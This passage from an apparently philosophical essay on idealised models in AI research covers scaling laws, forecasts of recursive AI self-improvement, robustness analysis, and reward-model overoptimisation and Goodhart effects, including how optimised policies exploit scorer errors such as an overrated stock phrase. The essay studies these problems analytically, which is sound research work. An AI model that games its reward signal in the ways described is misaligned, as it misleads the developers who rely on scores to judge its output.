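| b, β | 410.7, 0.28 | 2,085.4, 0.366 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best change in tokens per parameter with ten times the computing power | up about 25% | down about 6% |

The last row follows from the formula. Training needs computing power roughly proportional to P × D. For a given amount of computing power, the number of tokens per parameter that minimises the loss is proportional to that amount raised to (α − β)/(α + β). The two fits predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla, but only one implies that a larger network needs more data per parameter. An engineer could therefore have used either fit to predict Chinchilla's loss, but the choice would have mattered when planning a much larger network.

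Recent evidence supports the general approach within limits. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat Hoffmann's law as the basic model of pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. They also report that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems, have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by about 15 points for each tenfold increase. But the compute figures for systems trained since 2024 are uncertain, and companies have published little about how reward training scales.

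Researchers also disagree about how to model algorithmic progress. They often assume that an algorithm that doubles efficiency has the same effect as doubling the computing power, whatever the size of the network. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for pretraining improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small networks and 2.5 a year for the largest. Over five years, that is a factor of about 8 for the small networks and 98 for the largest, so no single figure for algorithmic progress would fit networks of every size. One explanation is that the best algorithms work only with a great deal of computing power. Another, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers looked for algorithms that suited the ever larger networks they were building.

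### A generic model of AI research

Which explanation is right affects what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Better systems might do better research, which would produce better systems, and so on. A very simple model of this process has one variable, the software level A, which measures how efficiently developers turn computing power into capable systems. A grows at the proportional rate

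(1/A) dA/dt = cA^(r−1)

where c sets the overall speed. The exponent r combines two opposing effects: better software contributes more to research, but further improvements become harder to find. It follows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
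| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years |

This is a generic use, because the equation describes a kind of process and no particular company or year, but we can still use it to correct a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues point out that machines able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably" would. With r at 0.8, machines could do all the research and each doubling would still take longer than the last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that knowing a feedback loop exists does not tell us how fast anything will grow.

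The model also shows that raising c makes progress faster without changing whether it accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to distinguish speed from acceleration, and notes that a feedback loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. If several organisations in that model share their improvements, the whole field can be self-amplifying even if no single organisation is.

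None of this gives a date. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, A becomes infinite after 7.7 years. If r is 1.05, it takes 29 years, although both values are above the threshold. A becomes infinite only because the model assumes that r never changes, and that assumption is certainly false.

Cunningham and colleagues describe one way r could fall. Suppose the compute used in training is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. If both processes start out using the same amount, making one a hundred times more efficient slightly less than doubles the efficiency of the whole. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets much better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work that people pay for.

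### From a threshold to a date

To find out whether actual AI research is above the threshold, someone has to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three quantities that must exceed 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index;
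- the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7.

They estimate the first at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, and the last at 6.5. One more point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They test this with a survey in which engineers at Anthropic reported that its Claude systems made them four times as productive. The Claude system they use for comparison scores 16 points more than one from early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold even though they think the engineers probably overestimated the gain.

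This particular use of the model is much less secure than the generic one. The same paper also lists Anson Ho's estimate that algorithmic efficiency across all stages of training has been rising tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, say that the gain per point seems to be rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their figures do not establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

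The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, goes further and estimates dates. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, then simulates how automation would speed up research. It gives special weight to research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the project's earlier model, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long if only research taste improved, although doublings still got faster in 38 per cent of the simulations. The full model also includes growing computing power, so its progress is faster than the 1.2 figure suggests.

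With median settings, the new model predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive in December 2031, about five years later than the earlier model's January 2027. About two years of the difference came from a smaller estimated effect of automation before that point, partly because the earlier model had left out diminishing returns to software research, which the forecasters had not noticed. They say that such improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. Leaving out diminishing returns amounts to setting r too high. Correcting this would affect plans made around 2027, but not the general lesson that progress accelerates above some threshold.

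AI Futures Project answers doubts about such forecasts by saying that people will form expectations anyway, and that a model at least makes their reasons explicit. This is a reasonable defence of building the model, but it gives no reason to trust the date. The project admits that only some of the model's settings rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, put his own median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches its date with a simpler model, but its settings are also "basically educated guesses".

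Another reply is that the exact numbers don't matter. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought, gives a probability of about 60 per cent that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year once AI had automated AI research. Their simulations hold computing power constant and make the supply of research labour proportional to the software level. Davidson and Houlden say that the exact figures are "obviously not to be trusted", but they still conclude that progress could easily be more than three times as fast, and would not be thirty times as fast without a major change of paradigm. Even a rough forecast is about the actual world, though. The limit of thirty depends on the simulations' settings just as the 60 per cent does, and nobody could derive it from the threshold alone.

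Even data that seem to show the feedback need careful interpretation. Progress on several tests of AI has been faster since 2024, as one would expect if AI were already speeding up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures forecasters, thinks it more likely that progress sped up because companies greatly increased their spending on reward training in 2024, and that they will not be able to keep increasing it at that rate. Attributing the faster progress to feedback because the curve has the right shape would repeat the mistake about Philadelphia. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials to measure how much a more capable system adds to researchers' productivity, since they could find almost no evidence on this.

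## When a false assumption changes the answer

Leaving out diminishing returns distorted the date the AI Futures forecasters predicted but not the lesson about a threshold, so a false assumption can distort one conclusion without affecting another. An idealisation is harmless to a conclusion if that conclusion would still hold when the false assumption was replaced with the truth.

Strevens would say that such a false assumption marks a factor that makes no difference. A researcher who studies trained networks can't replace the assumption with the truth and check whether her conclusion changes, but she can test it indirectly in two ways. In robustness analysis, she replaces the assumption with others, which may also be false, and sees whether her conclusion still holds. She can also look for evidence that connects the model directly to the networks.

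### Robustness analysis

In his 1966 paper on the limits of models, Levins also proposed that ecologists deal with those limits by studying a problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a central biological assumption. If the models agree, their shared result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In 1981 William Wimsatt extended the idea beyond models. People trust what they can detect or derive in several independent ways, such as a table they can both see and touch.

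Michael Weisberg set out the method in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), using the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. If N is the number of prey and P the number of predators,

dN/dt = gN − aNP and dP/dt = baNP − mP

where g is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the number of new predators per prey eaten. Both populations hold steady when there are bg/m predators for each prey. Suppose g is 1, m is 0.5 and b is 0.1, which gives one predator for every five prey. Fishing that removes both at a rate of 0.2 lowers g to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, leaving one predator for about every nine prey. Fishing therefore favours the prey. Volterra used this to explain why predators made up more of the Adriatic catch during the First World War, when there was less fishing.

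The model assumes that prey never run short of food. If an ecologist gives the prey a limited food supply, the numbers change but fishing still favours the prey. In Weisberg's method, the ecologist collects such models, finds the structure they share, and states that if predators and prey affect each other in this way, and nothing else interferes, then killing both indiscriminately favours the prey. The ecologist then varies the assumptions further to find where this conditional fails.

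Suppose the researcher's cleaning robot has nine billion possible actions, and only the photograph fools the camera. She replaces the perfect agent in her model with one that tries a thousand actions at random and keeps the highest-scoring one. This agent will find the photograph about once in nine million runs. But if one action in a hundred fools the camera, and all of these score higher than honest cleaning, it will almost always find one. The assumption of perfect optimisation mattered because it hid that the result depends on how common the tricks are among the actions a robot tries.

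### Agreement among false models

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models proves very little. If we know that one of the models is true, anything they all imply is true, but only because the true model implies it. If we know they are all false, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence, since they may agree because they share a false assumption.

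Wimsatt had already described such a case in biologists' models of group selection, the process by which traits spread because they help whole groups. Most of the models implied that group selection was too weak to matter. Michael Wade pointed out in 1978 that they shared some convenient assumptions. One was that migrants from every group mix in a single pool before founding new groups. This mixing removes most of the differences between groups that group selection depends on.

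Levins replied to Orzack and Sober by dividing each model into a core that all the models share and a part that varies. If the core implies the result whichever version of the varying part is used, it implies the result by itself, so it doesn't matter that most versions are false. Modellers rarely cover every possible version, but each new one that gives the same result rules out one more way the result could be an accident.

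Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended this more modest aim in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). Economists already know that many of their assumptions are false, but they don't know whether their results depend on them. Robustness analysis provides evidence about that. It does not provide evidence for the assumptions that describe the supposed mechanism, which need separate support. In his later paper, Lehtinen adds that generalising a model gives this benefit only when the same result about the same target is derived from less restrictive assumptions. Fitting the logistic model to horseweed after marmots gives no reason to think that its results about marmots would hold without its simplifications.

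Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied in 2011 that modellers seldom manage to replace all their convenient assumptions, so some false ones usually remain in the core of the model. I see no good general answer to this. Robustness analysis can show that a result doesn't depend on the assumptions someone has varied, but the rest have to be checked against evidence from outside the models.

### Link uncertainty

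In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan, Khalifa's co-author on idealisations, uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it models. She was writing about trained networks that scientists use as models of something else, and she argues that link uncertainty limits understanding more than the network's opacity does.

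One of her examples is a network that classifies photographs of skin as cancerous or harmless. Another is a network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Nobody can follow the inner workings of either network. Doctors already have good evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer. The researchers who built the second network suggested that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation, but there is far less evidence for this. We therefore learn much less about the subject from the second network, however accurate its predictions are.

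Opacity still matters indirectly, because it can hide a missing link. Some of the researchers behind the skin network later noticed that it was more likely to call a mole cancerous if the photograph included a ruler, which doctors tend to use to measure moles that worry them.

A simple model can still have link uncertainty, which is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the real system. Schelling's checkerboard model has plenty of it, and so do most formal models of AI, even when their proofs are easy to check.

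### A score that is partly error

A very small model of reward shows how much can depend on one assumption. Developers want answers with a high true value V, but they can see only a proxy score

U = V + X

where X is the scorer's error. They generate many answers and keep those with high scores. People often sum up the danger as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

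Suppose first that V and X are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among answers with score u, the probability of a true value v is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(u − v)²/2)

For a given score u, the probability density of the true value v is largest at u/2 and symmetrical around it, so the expected true value is u/2. For example, an answer that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. The score overstates the true value, but a higher score always means a better answer on average.

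Now suppose the error is usually 0 but is 10 in one case in a hundred, perhaps because the scorer overrates text that contains a certain stock phrase.

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, rare error of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 3 | −4.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Up to a score of 4, the second scorer is almost perfect. An answer that scores 6 either has a true value of 6 or has a true value of −4 and contains the phrase, and the latter is about 220 times as likely. An answer that scores 10 is almost certainly an average one that contains the phrase. Above 10, the expected true value rises again but stays 10 points below the score, because the error can't exceed 10 points.

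The developers could easily miss the difference, because the rare error has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.995, nearly the same as the normal error, and the correlation between score and true value is about 0.71 with either scorer. The difference matters a great deal once they use the scores to select answers. If they generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, its expected true value is as follows.

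| n | Normal error | Rare error of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 200 | 1.94 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.50 |

So the conclusion that more selection gives better answers can fail if the error is not normally distributed. The weaker conclusion that the chosen answer is never worse, on average, than one picked at random holds for any distribution of error, as long as error and true value are independent. Under that condition, a better answer always has at least as good a chance of selection as a worse one.

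### Overoptimisation in trained networks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of selection in real networks. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced them with scores from a network with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold standard. This network compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller scoring networks, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons to use as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by keeping whichever of n answers the proxy scored highest or by reward training, and scored the results with the gold-standard network.

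They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which says how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original policy. Keeping the best of n answers gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score R closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for the best of n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reward training

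where α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls. For the best of n, it peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it still worked at 60,000, which is a much better test than a good fit to old data.

They also considered the model with independent normal error, which implies that the gold score always rises with the proxy score. They did not see this, so at least one of the model's assumptions had to be wrong. They suspected that optimisation pushes answers outside the range the proxy learned from, much as training in the length model pushes summaries past their best length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives much the same account of more recent systems.

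The example with a rare error of 10 also produces a rise and then a fall, even though its error is independent of the true value and nothing goes out of range. This gives a how-possibly explanation of the curves, which the curves alone don't rule out. But the fitted formulas imply that the gold score eventually drops below its starting point and keeps falling. If that is right, independent error can't fully explain the best-of-n results, because it never makes selection worse than choosing at random.

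### Heavy-tailed error

Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that whether this can work depends on the tails of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above 0. They showed that if the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has both an average score as high as you like and a divergence as close to zero as you like.

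For example, suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x² for x above 1, so that the average score is 2. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A new policy that produces them once in a hundred answers has an average score of about 22, but its divergence from the original policy is only 0.08. A policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 answers has the same average and a divergence of 0.00015. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−x) of a score above x, a policy that produced scores above 1,000 once in a hundred answers would have a divergence of nearly 10.

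When the huge scores come from error and true value has a light tail, a policy that barely diverges from the original has almost the same true value, even though its score is far higher. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also proved that if error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit. The rare error of 10 counts as light-tailed because it has an upper limit, but it caused harm at moderate scores, which a theorem about the limit does not cover.

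The theorem proves that a bad policy exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow. They also point out that a network with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem therefore also assumes an idealised scorer, and is a useful guide to a real one only if the real scores reach very large values before hitting their maximum.

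### Looking for the tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open scoring networks, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each network, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with the larger one. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, though the larger network's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

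This suggests that the error has light tails, but only the scores were measured. Measuring the error would have required knowing the true value of each answer.

Later measurements have the same limitation. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores for partial solutions to mathematics problems. The top 20 per cent of scores matched a normal curve in all nine of its additional examples, although the lower scores did not. Tail estimates are also sensitive to the cut-off, the point where the tail is taken to begin. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) warns that a common method gives biased results if the researcher counts too much of the distribution as tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates stayed stable as the cut-off changed.

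Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common scoring networks look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier themselves. They raised a proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign, which makes the extreme scores enormous without changing the ranking of answers. When they trained a small language model on the altered scores with a KL penalty, its score from a stronger scoring network rose and then collapsed. With a different penalty, which gives more weight to large changes in the probability of individual answers, that score mostly rose and levelled off.

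Here someone varied the assumption in a real network, and the conclusion changed. The test doesn't fully isolate the assumption's effect, because larger scores also make a fixed penalty relatively weaker. The change would not have affected keeping the best of n answers, which uses only their ranking, so the shape of the tail can matter for one method of optimisation and not for another.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a system to attack a scoring network with strings of tokens that need not make sense. Under the KL penalty, the system's scores developed a heavier upper tail, and its ratings from an outside scorer rose and then fell. Samples from an ordinary chatbot would not have revealed this. Such samples are evidence about the errors present at the start of training, but a system under strong pressure to score well may later produce text unlike those samples.

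### When error depends on true value

If errors usually have light tails, why did Gao and colleagues see the gold score fall? Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are not independent: the features that earn undeserved points may also make answers worse. Normal distributions are enough to show what this can do. If V has variance p, X has variance q and their covariance is c, the expected true value at score u is

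u(p + c)/(p + q + 2c)

With p = 1, q = 4 and c = 0, an answer that scores 10 has an expected true value of 2. With c = −1.5, bad answers tend to get errors that raise their scores, and the expected true value falls to −2.5. Higher scores then indicate worse answers on average, even though none of the distributions has a heavy tail.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports that dependence does not change the basic result for normal distributions, and that selection keeps improving the true value. But the paper assumes that true value varies more than error, which guarantees that p + c is positive and so excludes the case above. Whether that assumption holds for a given scorer has to be measured.

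*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises earlier work as a progression in which heavier-tailed error makes optimisation first useless and then harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that this pattern can reverse when error depends on true value. In their example, the worst answers tend to get the largest errors, and the expected true value of answers scoring above a high score m shrinks roughly as 1/m^(s−1), where a larger s means a lighter tail. For m = 100, that factor is one ten-thousandth if s is 3 and one hundred-millionth if s is 5. The lighter tail gives a worse result because only a very bad answer gets an error that large.

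### A normal model that fits

After all this, it is a little surprising that a model with normal distributions can describe reward optimisation well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat it as choosing from a list of answers whose true values are independent and normal, using M comparisons between pairs. They prove that the average gain in true value is at most

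σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2rM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the limit on KL divergence and r is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't help anyone find a better answer than the best of those, and the best of many normal values grows only as the square root of a logarithm.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter scoring network as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for the square root of M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. The pattern held for larger proxies, for noisy comparisons and for a second method of optimisation. But ln M without the square root did almost as well with the smallest proxy, at 99.0 per cent, and slightly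 better when the comparisons were noisy. The results are therefore strong evidence that more data brings slowly diminishing gains, but weaker evidence for this exact formula.

The assumption of normality probably does little harm for the question Aouad and colleagues studied. They recorded the gold score at its peak for each proxy, so a collapse past the peak would not have affected their results. A developer can use their formula to estimate how much data to collect, but would need a different model to find out what happens past the peak.

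*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reward training also fits methods that train no separate scoring network, although a simple quadratic in d fits about as well. Together, these studies vary the size of the proxy, the amount of data and the method of optimisation, and overoptimisation keeps appearing. They also share an assumption, as the models of group selection did. In each study, a network rather than a person judges the true value of the answers. Gao and colleagues mention that scoring networks may be substantially correlated. If the proxy and the gold standard have the same weakness, an answer that exploits it will score highly with both, and the measured curve will keep rising while people like the answers less and less.

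## Simplified models of neural network training

Gao and colleagues found their formulas for overoptimisation by fitting curves to measurements of trained networks. Other researchers start from the rules of training and try to work out how a network will change. They have to simplify too, but unlike Schelling or the ecologists, they know exactly what rules the system they are modelling follows.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of training is possible. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers, each processing the output of the one before. A training run depends on the network's design, the data, the loss and the rule for updating the parameters. Developers have access to all of these and can record every parameter and gradient at every step. Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity,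 because billions of parameters affect one another and small changes in the settings can affect the outcome. They hope for a "mechanics" of learning that would predict coarse quantities, such as the average loss, without following each parameter.

*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a forum post by a researcher in the area, describes deep learning as the reverse of physics. Physicists usually discover special cases first. They had Newton's second law long before special relativity showed that it holds only far below the speed of light. Deep learning researchers already have the general law and are looking for special cases they can understand.

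### The smallest deep linear network

A network normally applies a nonlinear function between layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A deep linear network leaves these functions out, so each layer only multiplies and adds. It can compute only what a single such layer could, but it trains quite differently because its parameters multiply each other.

The smallest one has two parameters, or weights, a and b. It multiplies its input x by a to get a hidden value, then multiplies that by b to get its output. Let u be the product ab, and suppose the correct output is always sx, so that training should bring u to the target s. If the loss is ½(s − u)² and the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

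da/dt = b(s − u) and db/dt = a(s − u)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by their size, η. If the weights start equal, they stay equal, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation that ecologists use for marmots, so u grows slowly at first and again near the target. If u starts at u₀, it reaches half the target at

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s)

Suppose a network has one pair of weights for a strong pattern in the data, with s = 4, and another pair for a weak pattern, with s = 1. The product of the weights in each pair starts at 0.01.

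| t | Strong pattern (target 4) | Weak pattern (target 1) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 6.66 |
| 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.04 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 3.53 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 3.99 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 2.3 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

The network almost finishes learning the strong pattern before it makes much progress on the weak one, so the loss falls in steps. Smaller starting values make the steps more distinct. If both products start at 0.0001, the one for the strong pattern reaches half its target at a time of about 1.3, and the one for the weak pattern at about 4.6.

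The order comes from having two layers. A network with a single weight u would follow du/dt = s − u and get halfway to either target at about t = 0.7. With two layers, the gradient for a is small when b is small, and vice versa, so each pattern has to grow from almost nothing, at a rate that depends on its strength.

In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that the training of larger deep linear networks can be split into many separate equations of this kind. Simon and colleagues explain that this requires inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, and starting weights that already line up with the patterns in the data.

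### Putting back what the model leaves out

This looks like an embedded toy model, because the theory behind it is about as well confirmed as a theory can be. Engineers write the update rule into the training program themselves. Nguyen argues similarly in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that because a network is software, theorists and experimenters study the same mathematical object, whereas physicists have to ask whether their equations match the material world.

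We can put the size of the steps back into the model, just as the astronomer could add Jupiter's pull to hers. Suppose η is 0.3. The weak pattern still settles at its target, but the strong one keeps overshooting, and its u ends up jumping between about 2.1 and 5.2. Gradient descent is unstable where the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes in the most curved direction, exceeds 2/η. Here 2/η is about 6.7, while the curvature at the target is 2s, which is 8 for the strong pattern and 2 for the weak one. The continuous equation is therefore a good guide to the strong pattern when η is well below 0.25, but a bad one when η is above 0.25.

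The same limit appears in real networks. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when every step uses all the training data, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. The continuous equation cannot predict this because it doesn't contain η. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues added a penalty on curvature to the equation. According to Simon and colleagues, the corrected equation closely matched the whole course of training in realistic networks, for several methods of updating the parameters. Nearly all large-scale training uses random samples of the data, and for that kind of training such corrections exist only in special cases.

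Other omissions are harder to correct for. Nobody knows how to start from a deep linear network and add the nonlinear functions as a series of small corrections. Theorists have solved some models that are nonlinear in both the data and the parameters, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each captures only part of the behaviour and that no common framework connects them. Leaving out the nonlinear functions is therefore not what Frigg calls a controlled idealisation, unlike assuming small steps.

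The analogy with astronomy is weakest for data. An astronomer can predict a planet's path from a few masses, positions and velocities, but the gradient of a network's loss depends on every example in the training data. The two-weight model replaces all those examples with the number s. For a system trained on trillions of words, nobody knows which patterns should replace s or how strong they are. Simon and colleagues point to some regularities that many datasets share. For example, word frequencies in most languages follow a power law. But *Thoughts on learning mechanics* reports finding no satisfying theory of data. The closest candidate it mentions is the single-index model, in which the output depends on the input only through its position along one direction.

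These models share an update rule with real networks, but that doesn't make them approximately true of real networks. To find out whether a simplification matters, researchers usually have to train a real network and compare it with the model. Researchers who study segregation have no equivalent test, because they can't rerun the history of Chicago with different preferences.

### Where strong patterns come first

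Several kinds of network learn in roughly the order that the two-weight model predicts. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, cite studies in which small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, first learnt which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and later more complex patterns such as matching nested brackets. Simon and colleagues cite other work in which nonlinear networks learnt simple functions before complicated ones.

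These results may not all have the same cause. If a network has a single layer and its input has variance v, then

du/dt = v(s − u)

and it gets halfway to the target at about t = 0.7/v, whatever s is. Here the network first learns the patterns whose inputs vary most, even if they have little effect on the correct answer. In the transformers, a third explanation is that some skills depend on others. A network may be unable to use long sequences until it can use short ones, however strong the patterns are. Observing that a network learns simple things first therefore doesn't show that it does so for the reason the two-weight model gives.

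The order also depends on how training starts. If the weak pattern's product started at 0.4 rather than 0.01, it would get halfway at t = 0.2, well before the strong one. There are possible counterexamples in real networks too. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on tables of modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. Some networks memorised the answers they were given, and only much later began to get right the answers they hadn't been given. If the general rule is simpler than a list of memorised answers, these networks learned the simpler solution second.

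The claim that networks learn "simple things first" may become circular if it is defended by saying that memorising was simpler for the network, because "simple" may then just mean "learned first". Simon and colleagues list finding a precise measure of simplicity among the field's open problems. The claim about deep linear networks avoids this problem because the strength of a pattern is defined before training begins.

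### Two infinitely wide networks

The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it, each of which produces one number. Theorists often assume that the width is infinite, much as physicists assume that a gas has infinitely many molecules. They can then describe the neurons as a population without following each one.

The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of contributions from its n neurons. Theorists have to scale this sum so that it doesn't grow without limit as n increases, and they can divide it by either √n or n. Suppose training has to change the output by 1, and every neuron's contribution changes by the same amount δ. If they divide by √n, the output changes by √n × δ, so δ has to be 1/√n. This is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons, and δ shrinks towards zero as the network widens. If they divide by n, the output changes by δ, so each neuron's contribution has to change by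 1 however many neurons there are.

Dividing by √n leads to the lazy limit. The parameters barely move from their starting values w₀, so theorists can replace the network with a linear approximation:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

This is still a complicated function of the input x, but it is linear in the parameters, and training it is like fitting a linear regression. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that the process depends on what they called the neural tangent kernel:

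K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the network's output for example x. In the lazy limit, the kernel stays the same throughout training, so theorists can solve the training equations and predict how well the network will do on new data.

But the hidden neurons respond to each input as they did before training, so the network learns only by recombining the features it started with. Dividing by n instead gives the feature-learning limit, in which the neurons come to respond to patterns in the data.

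The two-weight network can behave in either way. If a starts at 10 and b at 0, the output starts at zero and

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

Training keeps a² − b² fixed at 100, and a² + b² rises only to about 100.3 even for the strong pattern. As a result, the product gets halfway to its target at about t = 0.007 for both patterns, so the network learns neither one first. The weight a, which determines the hidden value, rises by less than 0.1 per cent. When both weights start at 0.1, a grows twentyfold while the network learns the strong pattern.

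Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a larger network in 2019, and Simon and colleagues repeated their experiment. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate a network with three, and varied only a multiplier on its output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and turned towards the directions used by the three neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

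The lazy limit can be useful. Simon and colleagues mention evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model, stays close to it. But the limit often overestimates how much data a network needs, because real networks can learn useful features that let them train on less.

Both limits assume infinitely many neurons, which no real network has, so this false assumption can't explain why one limit misses what the other captures. Strevens's account of idealisation explains the difference better. Under his account, assuming infinite width amounts to claiming that the exact number of neurons makes no difference once there are enough of them, which may be nearly true. The lazy limit also implies that changes in the hidden features make no difference, which is false for most of the tasks people train networks to do.

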